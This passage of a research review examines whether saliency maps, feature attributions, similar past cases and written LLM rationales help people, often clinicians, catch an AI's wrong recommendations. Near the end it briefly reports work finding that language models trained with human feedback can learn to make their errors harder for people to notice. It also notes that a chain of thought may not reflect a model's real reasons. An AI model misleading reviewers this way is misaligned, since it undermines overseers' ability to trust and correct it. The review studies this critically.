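In most hospitals, no one will have told the reviewer that the model might have a fault, or what kind. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines how much that matters. The researchers deliberately created spurious signals, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection with the task. In hand X-rays used to estimate children's bone age, for example, they pasted a hospital's tag on every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They used a network as a faulty model if adding the tag to other X-rays made it predict that age group more than 85% of the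 time. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, saliency maps usually highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the maps and an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods, where 1 is a perfect match. But the maps also highlighted the tag for models that did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a reviewer who saw a highlighted tag could easily reject a good model. None of the four methods revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

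The harder test used ordinary images without the tag, which may be all that a user has. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps did not reveal the fault, but their figures are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the faulty model's maps of hand X-rays had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 to the sound model's maps, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. The maps therefore differed, but a user with only the faulty model could not make that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious signals.

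Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend using it. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Among those who saw saliency maps without a warning, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 3 for a faulty one, so they favored the faulty model less but did not reject it. The medians were the same among those who had been warned, so the warning does not seem to have helped them reject the faulty model.

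The only participants who clearly rejected a faulty model had received a warning and a different kind of explanation, which scored concepts that the researchers had defined in advance, including the spurious signal itself. In the mammography case, the equivalent would be showing the doctor a bar labelled "clinic's report template". He would probably understand it, but a developer who knew enough to add that label would already have found the fault.

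### When a heat map shows where to look

Some experiments have had much better results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers in an electronics factory to inspect products for defects, in a total of 9,600 assessments. Workers who saw heat maps had a median error rate about one fifth that of workers who saw only the AI's output. In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays and were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. This is one of the main studies Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring use to defend added explanations, because heat maps made the experts more likely both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

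One likely reason for the difference from Jabbour's trial is that reviewers could use the map to check the recommendation themselves. If a map colours one corner of a circuit board, a worker can check that corner for a scratch without knowing anything about the model. The map reduces the work of checking, as the drawn path did in Fok and Weld's maze. In Jabbour's trial, the coloured bones were evidence about the model but didn't help reviewers judge whether the patient had pneumonia. Even a map that helps with checking is less useful when the model has missed a defect, since the map may not colour it.

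Highlighting a location does not always help reviewers, even when the target is visible. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, but the predictions had left so little room for improvement that a study of this size could have missed a small benefit.

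Attributions for tabular data have done no better in recent work. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to review 3,735 cases from five datasets, one of which contained real financial transactions. For each case, the reviewers saw the model's score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons, and decided whether the case was a risk. None of the eight versions of the Shapley value reliably made reviewers more accurate than they were with no explanation. Three versions raised the odds that reviewers reported greater confidence by about 50% to 60%. The size of the model's error had the strongest influence on whether reviewers were right. The further the model's score was from the truth, the more likely they were to be wrong. This may be partly because the same cases are hard for both models and people.

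*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found a similar problem among ten clinicians who were predicting whether patients would need to go into hospital. They agreed with the AI in 86% of cases on average, and often when it was wrong. The AI's wrong predictions were also for patients whose outcomes were harder to predict, and ten clinicians are too few to tell whether the AI's influence or the difficulty of the cases led them to agree.

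The way people read a bar chart may explain some of these results. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud as they used explanations to predict an AI's answers. When the bars showed both the size and the direction of each input's effect, all the participants who saw them came to add up the bars, or at least the biggest ones, and choose the side with the larger total. This is a sensible way to predict the model's answer, but a doctor who has a recommendation already knows that answer, and because Shapley values always add up to the output, adding them only gives him the same answer again. In the mammography case, he would start from 0.9, add 0.9 and 1.3, and get the 3.1% already on his screen, which might well make him more confident.

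### Would exact contributions help?

Some of these difficulties come from summarising a complicated model. In a linear model, each input's contribution is exactly its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the baseline value, so no attribution method could improve on that calculation. In the apartment experiments, the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate for an apartment with three bathrooms was exactly $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one.

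Yet in three of four experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see those weights corrected the model's large mistakes less than people who could not. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's estimate before giving their own. Those who knew the weights of the two-input model guessed well, so they already had a figure that was much too high when they priced the apartment with an unusual layout, and this might have pulled their own estimates upward. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and the people who saw the weights still did worse unless a message pointed out the unusual layout.

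The exception was the third experiment, in which 1,000 participants priced all the apartments themselves before learning there would be a model. People who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes about as well as people who did not, but no better. Participants may have noticed the apartments' strange layouts while pricing them without help.

Seeing the model's estimate could also make people less accurate. In the first two experiments, a comparison group estimated prices without the model. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, this group came closer to the true price than people who saw the model's estimate, with or without its weights. On ordinary apartments, the model made people more accurate.

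These results challenge one argument for readable models, but not all of them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that adding explanations to opaque models perpetuates bad practice and could do serious harm, and that developers should build models people can understand from the start. In her view, an added explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, making the original unnecessary. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody could use an opaque model unless they had proved that no readable model was about as accurate.

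The apartment experiments support her on accuracy. The models with two and eight inputs were almost equally accurate, and both explained 82% of the variation in prices. The experiments also support her on finding faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the model's weights that it would overvalue it. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. They had time to study the model and were looking for a weakness, while the participants had to price one apartment after another.

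A readable model would probably help in the same way in the mammography case. An analyst reading the list of phrases and their weights might wonder why a phrase about the position of the patient's arms raised the risk of cancer, and could remove it before any doctor used the software. This is a good reason to prefer readable models where they are accurate enough, but it doesn't show that a doctor with the same list and one patient in front of him would catch the error.

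Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring argue that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the model's reasoning. Like Fok and Weld, they point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements, and they add that doctors rely on those explanations anyway. This is a fair answer to Rudin's point about faithfulness. But a doctor can ask a colleague further questions, and both of them can look at the patient, so an attribution needs to give the doctor something comparable to check.

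### An input that is plainly wrong

A feature attribution most clearly helps a reviewer catch a wrong recommendation when it leads him to a fact about the case that he can compare with what he knows. Suppose a mammography patient's record wrongly lists a mother and a sister with breast cancer because someone copied another woman's family history into it. The software scores each field separately and gives family history the highest score. The doctor asks the patient about her sister, and she says she doesn't have one. He now has a reason to discard the estimate, so he corrects the record and runs the model again to get a new one.

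This works because the input has a familiar name and the patient knows its true value. The size of the score hardly matters, so the arguments about baselines matter less. The attribution shows the doctor which few fields to check first. A list of all the inputs would also contain the mistake, but it could have hundreds of fields. The attribution can't help with a fact missing from the record, such as a relative's diagnosis that nobody entered.

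An input can also be correct but plainly irrelevant, like a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A radiologist who has heard that models sometimes rely on tags can check whether the attribution map highlights the tag, as Adebayo and colleagues did. A highlighted tag is a reason to investigate but not proof that the model relied on it, because their maps often highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. Covering the tag and running the model again would show whether the tag affected the recommendation.

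It is harder to judge whether an input is irrelevant than whether it is factually wrong, because an input that looks odd may still be a good predictor. A lender's reviewer who sees "age of automobile" near the top of a list can judge no better than the applicant whether it is a good ground for refusal. A patient's age is even harder to judge, because clinicians can legitimately consider it when diagnosing pneumonia, but it is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia in everyone over 80. A line of text naming age as the main reason might have been easier for the clinicians in Jabbour's trial to notice than colour over a patient's bones, but the trial tested only heat maps.

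## Do similar past cases help reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Similar past cases can help reviewers catch wrong recommendations, and they work best when the software includes cases that cast doubt on the model's answer, such as ones it got wrong or ones with a different answer. When every case agrees with the model, people tend to accept its answer more readily, whether it is right or wrong. Trials with doctors have measured whether seeing similar cases improves diagnosis, but not how often it helps them reject a wrong answer.

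### How software finds a similar case

Retrieval software usually takes the list of numbers that one of a neural network's last layers produces for a case, called the case's vector, and treats it as a position in space. It stores the vectors of past cases in advance. When a new case x arrives, the software calculates how far it lies from each stored case x′, often as the straight-line distance

d(x, x′) = √[Σⱼ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′))²]

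where hⱼ(x) is the j-th number in the vector of x. It then displays the few stored cases with the smallest distances. A vector can contain thousands of numbers, and nobody can say what most of them represent.

Suppose the vector in the invented mammography model had only three numbers, each from 0 to 10, which happened to track age, breast density and the clinic's stock phrases. The patient's vector is (5, 4, 9). A woman of the same age and density whose report came from another clinic has the vector (5, 4, 1), so she is 8 units away. An older woman with denser breasts from the same clinic has the vector (8, 7, 9), so she is about 4.2 units away (√(3² + 3² + 0²)). The software would retrieve the older woman, although most doctors would consider the woman of the same age and density more similar.

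The information shown with each case also matters. In *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) stress that retrieved cases need documented follow-up and a reliable diagnosis, ideally from a tissue sample or another accepted test. Otherwise, even a very close match can mislead. Showing the date helps too, since a woman who had her mammogram last month may be listed as healthy only because a cancer has not had time to appear.

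### Neighbours, prototypes and influential cases

The closest stored cases are called nearest neighbours. Developers often add them to a finished network, where they don't affect its prediction, but they can also be used to make the prediction. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a classifier that finds the 20 nearest training images and outputs their most common label.

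A prototype network compares parts of an image with examples that it selected during training. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, describe two such networks for identifying birds. One, ProtoPNet, learns ten small image patches for each of 200 species. It finds the region of a new photograph that best matches each patch and calculates a score for every species k:

scoreₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ · sⱼ

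Here sⱼ is the similarity to patch j, and wₖⱼ is how much that patch counts towards species k. The network picks the species with the highest score. The other network, ProtoTree, follows a decision tree to a species, checking at each branch whether a particular patch is present. The patches determine the answer in both networks, but the similarity scores depend on learned features.

Influence functions look for the training cases that most changed the output. In principle, a developer could remove a training case z, retrain the model and see how much its output for x changed:

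influence of z on x = f(x) − f₋z(x)

where f is the model trained on everything and f₋z is the model trained without z. Doing this for 100,000 cases would take 100,000 rounds of training, so influence functions estimate the change mathematically from the finished model. An influential case need not resemble the current one. A healthy woman from another clinic might have influenced the mammography estimate because her report lacked the stock phrases, which helped the model to associate them with cancer. That would be useful to a developer tracing an error back to the data, but harder for a doctor to interpret. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, mention influence functions as a more sophisticated way to choose examples, but they showed their own participants nearest neighbours.

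### Why a past case counts as evidence

Unlike a feature attribution, which describes the model, a past case with a known outcome describes what happened to a person, and those facts do not depend on the model. A doctor can read the earlier patient's record and disregard the case if they decide the patient was not comparable. In the FDA's passing example, software provides this kind of evidence by comparing a lung patient's step counts with those of similar people.

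A reviewer can learn little about a rare outcome from a few cases, however. If the mammography patient's risk were 3.1%, five women with the same risk would all be free of cancer about 85% of the time (0.969⁵), compared with about 96% at the average risk of 0.9%. Seeing five similar women without cancer would therefore barely help the doctor choose between the two estimates. He would need the outcomes of hundreds of similar women, and even those outcomes would mislead him if most of the women had come to the clinic because they were at high risk.

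The doctor can learn more from where the cases came from. Suppose all five similar patients attended the same clinic. If the display shows only their ages, breast density and outcomes, he sees nothing odd. If it also names the clinic, he may wonder why all five went there. If it shows that a genetics service referred four of them, he can ask his patient why she went to that clinic and learn that she lives nearby. He then has a specific reason to doubt the estimate, although he still doesn't know that the model responds to a report template. He might also miss the clue, because it isn't surprising for patients from one area to use the same clinic.

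Retrieving similar past cases can provide some evidence even when the model relies on a feature that has no name. If a model flags a lung because of a texture the radiologist can't see, the software could report that cancer developed in 60 of the 200 past patients most similar to this one in the model's internal representation. That rate is more specific to this patient than a single accuracy figure for everyone the model flags. But the radiologist has to trust the model's selection of those 200 patients, since she can't see what they have in common.

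### Similar in what respect?

Cases that are close in the model's space may not be similar in any way that a reviewer cares about. In one example from Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, a classifier labelled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute. The photograph's nearest neighbours were pictures of parachutes against a blue sky with clouds, and the ibex was standing in front of a similar sky. Anyone can see that mistake, but it would be much harder to notice that two chest scans were close because they came from the same scanner.

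Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) point out in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology* that most medical systems find the image that looks most similar, which may not be the closest match in disease or severity. The right kind of similarity also depends on the question. According to Spada and colleagues, a radiologist making a diagnosis cares about a lesion's shape, while one monitoring treatment cares about how its volume has changed. Current systems combine everything into one distance, and none lets the radiologist choose which kind of similarity to use.

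Specialists do not always agree on which cases are similar. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists rated the five chest scans that software had retrieved for each of 50 patients with obstructive lung disease. One scored 76.4% of the scans at least four out of five for similarity, and the other scored 53.2% that high.

### Examples compared with attributions

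Chen and colleagues compared showing people similar past cases with showing them feature attributions. Thirteen people used census details to judge whether someone in the United States earned more than $50,000, and another 13 identified people's occupations from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and later judged them again with AI recommendations, ten of which were right and six wrong. They also saw a feature attribution for half of the cases and, for the other half, the two nearest training cases with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

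The table shows how often participants were right overall and when the AI was wrong. The figures for when the AI was wrong come from the study's counts.

| | Income, all cases | Income, AI wrong | Occupation, all cases | Occupation, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.1% | 41% | 60.0% | 47% |
| AI with attributions | 60.6% | 18% | 64.4% | 23% |
| AI with similar cases | 71.1% | 38% | 71.2% | 49% |

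The AI alone was right in 62.5% of cases, so people shown similar cases were more accurate in both tasks than either the AI or people working alone. They also caught about twice as many of the AI's errors as people shown attributions did, but they were no better on those cases than they had been without AI. The examples let them benefit from correct recommendations without the harm that the attributions seemed to do when the AI was wrong. No group saw recommendations alone, so it is unclear whether the examples reduced over-reliance or the attributions increased it. Chen and colleagues call these results exploratory because the sample was small.

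The model's mistakes on the neighbours were an effective warning. When a recommendation was wrong and the model had also been wrong about both neighbours, participants gave the right answer 20 times out of 23. For the other wrong recommendations, they did so only 14 times out of 55. The model was never wrong about both neighbours when its recommendation was right, so the warning caused no false alarms in this small set of cases. The warning depended on showing the neighbours' true answers, because the model's predictions alone would not have revealed its mistakes.

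The participants could also see how the examples resembled the case they were reviewing. Chen and colleagues measured similarity using the original inputs, such as age, working hours and the words in a biography, rather than a network's learned features. One participant noticed that a person's biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did both example biographies, which described professors, and realised that the AI was wrong to call the person a teacher. This reasoning would be much harder if the examples had been matched on a pattern nobody could see.

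Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated this experiment with 14 AI models in place of human participants. In the income task, the people in Chen and colleagues' study had been most accurate with similar cases, less accurate without AI and least accurate with attributions. All 14 models produced a ranking that correlated positively with this one, but a random ranking of three conditions has an even chance of doing so. Only four models reproduced the order exactly, and for six the correlation's margin of error included negative values. In the occupation task, the models were so accurate without help that the researchers left the task out of their main analysis.

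The original result came from only 13 people, so a matching ranking would not show that it was correct. A matching ranking also would not measure how often human reviewers would catch an error. Kenny and colleagues say that their method should complement tests with people, not replace them.

### When every example agrees with the model

Three studies led by Giang Nguyen tested examples with photographs. Participants saw a photograph and the model's label for it, and decided whether the label was right. The first study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), used as examples the three closest training images with the same label as the model's answer. If the model called a dog a Gordon setter, all three examples were Gordon setters. Of the 320 lay participants, some judged everyday images and the rest judged dog breeds.

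The second study, by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, analysed 709 submissions and included a test with bird photographs. Some participants saw up to five neighbours from the predicted species. For others, the software also marked five pairs of matching patches in the photograph and each neighbour. In the third study, *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 33 people saw five neighbours from the predicted species, while another 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five species the model ranked as most likely.

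The table shows d′ for each group, calculated from that group's rates. d′ measures how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

| Study and display | Detection rate | False override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nguyen and colleagues, 2021: everyday images** | | | |
| Label and confidence score | 60.8% | 14.4% | 1.34 |
| With neighbours | 63.3% | 10.7% | 1.58 |
| **Nguyen and colleagues, 2021: dog breeds** | | | |
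| Label and confidence score | 41.7% | 24.9% | 0.47 |
| With neighbours | 33.0% | 20.4% | 0.39 |
| **Nguyen and colleagues, 2022: birds** | | | |
| Label and confidence score | 41.2% | 10.1% | 1.05 |
| With neighbours | 33.2% | 3.7% | 1.35 |
| With neighbours and matching patches | 53.5% | 14.0% | 1.17 |
| **Nguyen and colleagues, 2023: birds** | | | |
| Neighbours from the predicted species | 22.3% | 9.0% | 0.58 |
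| Neighbours from five species | 49.3% | 20.2% | 0.82 |

For everyday images, neighbours helped a little with both kinds of error. People know what common objects and animals look like, so they can often see that the neighbours differ from the photograph. For dogs and birds, people with neighbours from the predicted class caught fewer wrong labels and overrode fewer right ones than people without them. Their d′ was slightly lower for dogs and higher for birds. The neighbours therefore seem mainly to have made people accept more labels, rather than made them worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. The bird results are harder to interpret because each group in the 2022 study saw different photographs and a different classifier's decisions.

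The way the software chose the neighbours explains much of this. It searched images of the predicted breed or species for those most like the photograph, so it always showed the best available evidence for the model's answer. If the model had confused two similar breeds, the neighbours could look almost identical to the dog in the photograph and still be the wrong breed. A lay reviewer could not know that another breed would have matched better.

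The dog experiment also shows that high accuracy can hide missed errors. The researchers deliberately included many difficult photographs and wrong labels. When they estimated accuracy for a more typical mix, people with neighbours had the highest accuracy of any group, 82.9%. But these people caught fewer errors than people with only a confidence score, on easy, medium and hard photographs alike.

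Showing neighbours from several species more than doubled the share of wrong labels that people caught in the 2023 study. People became more suspicious, but the rise in d′ shows that they also got better at telling right labels from wrong ones. However, they overrode twice as many right labels. Half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, whereas the model was right about 88.6% of the time on the full set of test photographs. If people kept the same error rates on that set, about 76% of their decisions would be correct with five species and 83% with one, compared with 88.6% if they accepted every label. The five-species display would therefore be worth using only where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a right label.

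Other experiments give only limited support. In *CoProNN* (2024), participants who saw neighbours chosen by concept accepted 23.5% of wrong species suggestions, compared with 29.3% in a control group. Each participant saw only two wrong suggestions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) found that neighbours helped people predict when a classifier would mislabel an image whose true label they already knew. The neighbours also seemed to change what people themselves thought the image showed. A reviewer whose judgement shifts towards the model's is a less independent check on it.

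### When a network compares parts

Prototype networks show reviewers the comparisons that produced the answer, which might seem to make review easier. Kim and colleagues tested this as part of 19 studies with 950 participants in total. Participants saw pairs of image regions that the network had matched, rated how similar they were, and then judged whether the network's prediction was right. The researchers hid the bird species' names so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

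Participants believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's right predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, they believed 66.0% of the right predictions and 62.8% of the wrong ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.5 for ProtoPNet and 0.1 for ProtoTree, so ProtoTree's explanations hardly helped people distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. Participants understood how a decision tree works, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. But their ratings of how similar the matched regions were barely correlated (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores, so seeing which regions the network matched did not show them why it scored those regions as similar.

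*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the study's design because people are unreliable when they rate vague ideas on a fine scale, and because hiding the network's similarity scores removed part of its reasoning. The study also had no group without explanations, because a photograph and an unnamed prediction would have given people nothing to judge. It therefore shows that the explanations often failed to expose errors, but not that they made people more likely to accept those errors.

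### Trials with radiologists

Radiologists have tested retrieval of similar cases mainly as a way to reach a diagnosis. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) studied Siemens software for interstitial lung diseases, a group of conditions that inflame and scar the lungs. The radiologist marks a suspicious region on a CT scan, and the software searches a database of more than 800 cases covering 78 diagnoses. It returns a ranked list of diseases with example scans, typical signs and common pitfalls. Its makers trained the network to place scans with the same disease pattern close together, so its matches should be closer to those a doctor would choose than the matches from a network trained for some other purpose.

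Two trainee radiologists read 14 scans without the software and read them again with it six weeks later. They were right in 10 of 28 readings the first time and 13 of 28 the second. One trainee improved from five correct diagnoses to eight, and the other stayed at five. The abstract gives a larger improvement, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but those figures come from different sets of patients, and the difference was not statistically significant.

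An earlier trial found a much larger benefit. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, three novices read 50 lung scans and got 18%, 28% and 44% of them right. Two months later, they read the same scans with retrieval and got 84%, 82% and 90% right. However, the software also gave them a textbook and let them narrow the list using clinical information such as smoking history, so the similar cases may account for only part of the gain. Spada and colleagues list other encouraging results, including one trial in which nine readers classified a pattern of lung scarring more accurately and agreed with each other more often.

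The ranked list of diseases in these trials is itself a kind of recommendation, and it can be wrong. In Böttcher and colleagues' study, the first result matched at least one pattern in the marked region in 45 of 61 searches. The researchers did not report the radiologists' diagnoses separately for good and bad results, so we can't tell whether the radiologists noticed the poor matches in the other 16. Four of the 28 patients had normal lungs, but the software does not consider normal cases, so a radiologist who marked a healthy region would still get a list containing only diseases.

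## Do written rationales help reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

Written rationales usually make reviewers more willing to accept a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. In a few experiments they have also helped people catch errors, mostly when readers could check the reasoning against a text or data in front of them. In one trial, radiologists diagnosed more accurately when given step-by-step rationales, but the figures do not show that the radiologists caught more of the model's mistakes.

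### Three kinds of rationale

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and what it has already written influences what comes next. If it gives its answer first, the rationale that follows cannot have affected the answer. That rationale argues for a conclusion already fixed, and a different model could write it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but it may not report the model's real reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that this can happen in clinical models even when the answer is right. Many users also never see the full chain of thought. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of it.

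A third kind of rationale cites documents that the reader can open. The software searches a collection of documents, adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, and has the model write an answer with links to them. As with the studies in the FDA's chemotherapy example, the reader can check these documents without trusting the model, and may find that they do not support the answer.

Suppose the software in the invented mammography case passes its estimate of 3.1% to a language model, which writes a rationale for the doctor. It writes that the patient has dense breasts and an aunt who had breast cancer, that both raise her risk, and that an extra ultrasound is therefore reasonable. The doctor confirms both facts in her record and knows from his training that both are risk factors. But most of the increase in her estimate comes from the clinic's report template, which the rationale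 omits. The doctor has checked everything in the rationale and still missed the error, and he may now be more confident than if he had seen only the number. A chain of thought might be no better, since a model can go through the familiar risk factors step by step and still leave out the template.

### A trial with radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of written advice on 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist read the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without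 advice. The others saw advice in one of the three formats, written by a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

The standard format gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second was a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each. The third was a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct any of GPT-4's mistakes. In the table, gains in accuracy are in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. "Followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's first choice.

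| | Standard | Five diagnoses | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Model's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain over no advice | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
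| Followed wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the model's chain of thought were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard format (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's explanation of its reasoning helped doctors identify and correct its errors.

The figures for wrong advice do not support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the advice with a chain of thought and 30.6% with the standard format. In some other standard-format cases, the diagnosis was wrong but the brief explanation was acceptable. With those included, the percentages imply that radiologists followed 34 of 120 wrong diagnoses in the standard format, or about 28%. So they caught about 72% of wrong diagnoses with the standard format and 70% with the chain of thought.

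Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15, and each case is worth five percentage points of a radiologist's accuracy. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought also accepted correct diagnoses more often, particularly when the explanation was faulty. They were right to accept those diagnoses, but a reader who judges a diagnosis by its reasoning should doubt it more when the reasoning is wrong.

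The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the better advice. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the standard format. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the standard format, and they found no significant effect of format. Judging from the percentages, only eight of the 20 cases were kept, so this was a weak test. Spitzer and colleagues add that this test left out the cases in which advice made the most difference.

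Better advice may therefore not explain the whole gain. Some of the rest could come from radiologists accepting right diagnoses more often. A chain of thought might also help a radiologist who rejects the model's diagnosis find the right one, and a count of overrides would not show this. The model's diagnosis was wrong in only four of the chain-of-thought group's cases, so a different selection of cases could easily have changed the result. According to Spitzer and colleagues, the model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so none of the formats achieved complementary performance.

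The chain of thought looks much better than the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list followed 80.0% of the first choices that were wrong and had a wrong explanation. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. That could explain why they missed diagnoses that were not on the list, but not why they preferred a wrong first choice to a right second one. The short justifications may have made each diagnosis sound reasonable without showing how to distinguish it from the others.

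### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2023) compared how well a language model's explanations and search results helped people check factual claims. People relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Showing people explanations of both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback could make a model's errors harder for people to notice. This training rewards a model for answers that people approve of, and a convincing wrong answer can earn the same approval as a right one.

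Palod and colleagues followed up the idea of giving both sides. They showed high-school graduates answers by DeepSeek R1, a model that reveals its full chain of thought, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The researchers chose problems too hard for most participants, so they had to judge each answer from the explanation. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. The rates below are calculated from their published accuracy figures.

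| Display | Detection rate | False override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46.7% | 39.1% | 0.19 |
| Full chain of thought | 44.8% | 24.0% | 0.58 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 47.9% | 35.4% | 0.32 |
| Case for the answer | 41.7% | 25.0% | 0.46 |
| Case for and against the answer | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |

Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who read a one-sided case for the answer accepted more wrong answers, and those who read the case for and against it caught more. d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was as high with the full chain of thought as with the two-sided explanation, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved this ability. The two groups seem to have been about equally good at telling right from wrong, with those who read the chain of thought more inclined to accept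 any answer. The two-sided explanation would be preferable where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

These differences are small for groups of 25, and even the best detection rate was barely above one half, as one would expect if the participants couldn't check the steps. An explanation can misapply a law of physics, and a reader who hasn't learned to apply that law is unlikely to notice. Participants rated the chain of thought and its summary as the least helpful displays for understanding how the model reached its answer, although many researchers regard the chain of thought as a record of that process.

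Written reasoning can make even trained reviewers more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave them a verdict, which was right 80% of the time, and in some rounds added written reasoning. When the verdict was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision in 66% of cases with the verdict alone and 75% with the reasoning. For the other participants, the figure rose from 76% to 80%. These were hard cases, since tutors without any AI also got 52% of them wrong. The reasoning also made both groups less likely to reject right verdicts. The two effects largely cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve significantly, although tutors spent about ten seconds on each case with the reasoning instead of six.

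The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a similar shift. In it, 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable. They received advice from GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, which had assessed each listing from its photographs and specifications. The researchers chose listings so that this advice was correct 75% of the time. Participants accepted 69.9% of the correct advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the explanations did not help people reject wrong advice because they described how the model reached its conclusion without adding evidence about the car.

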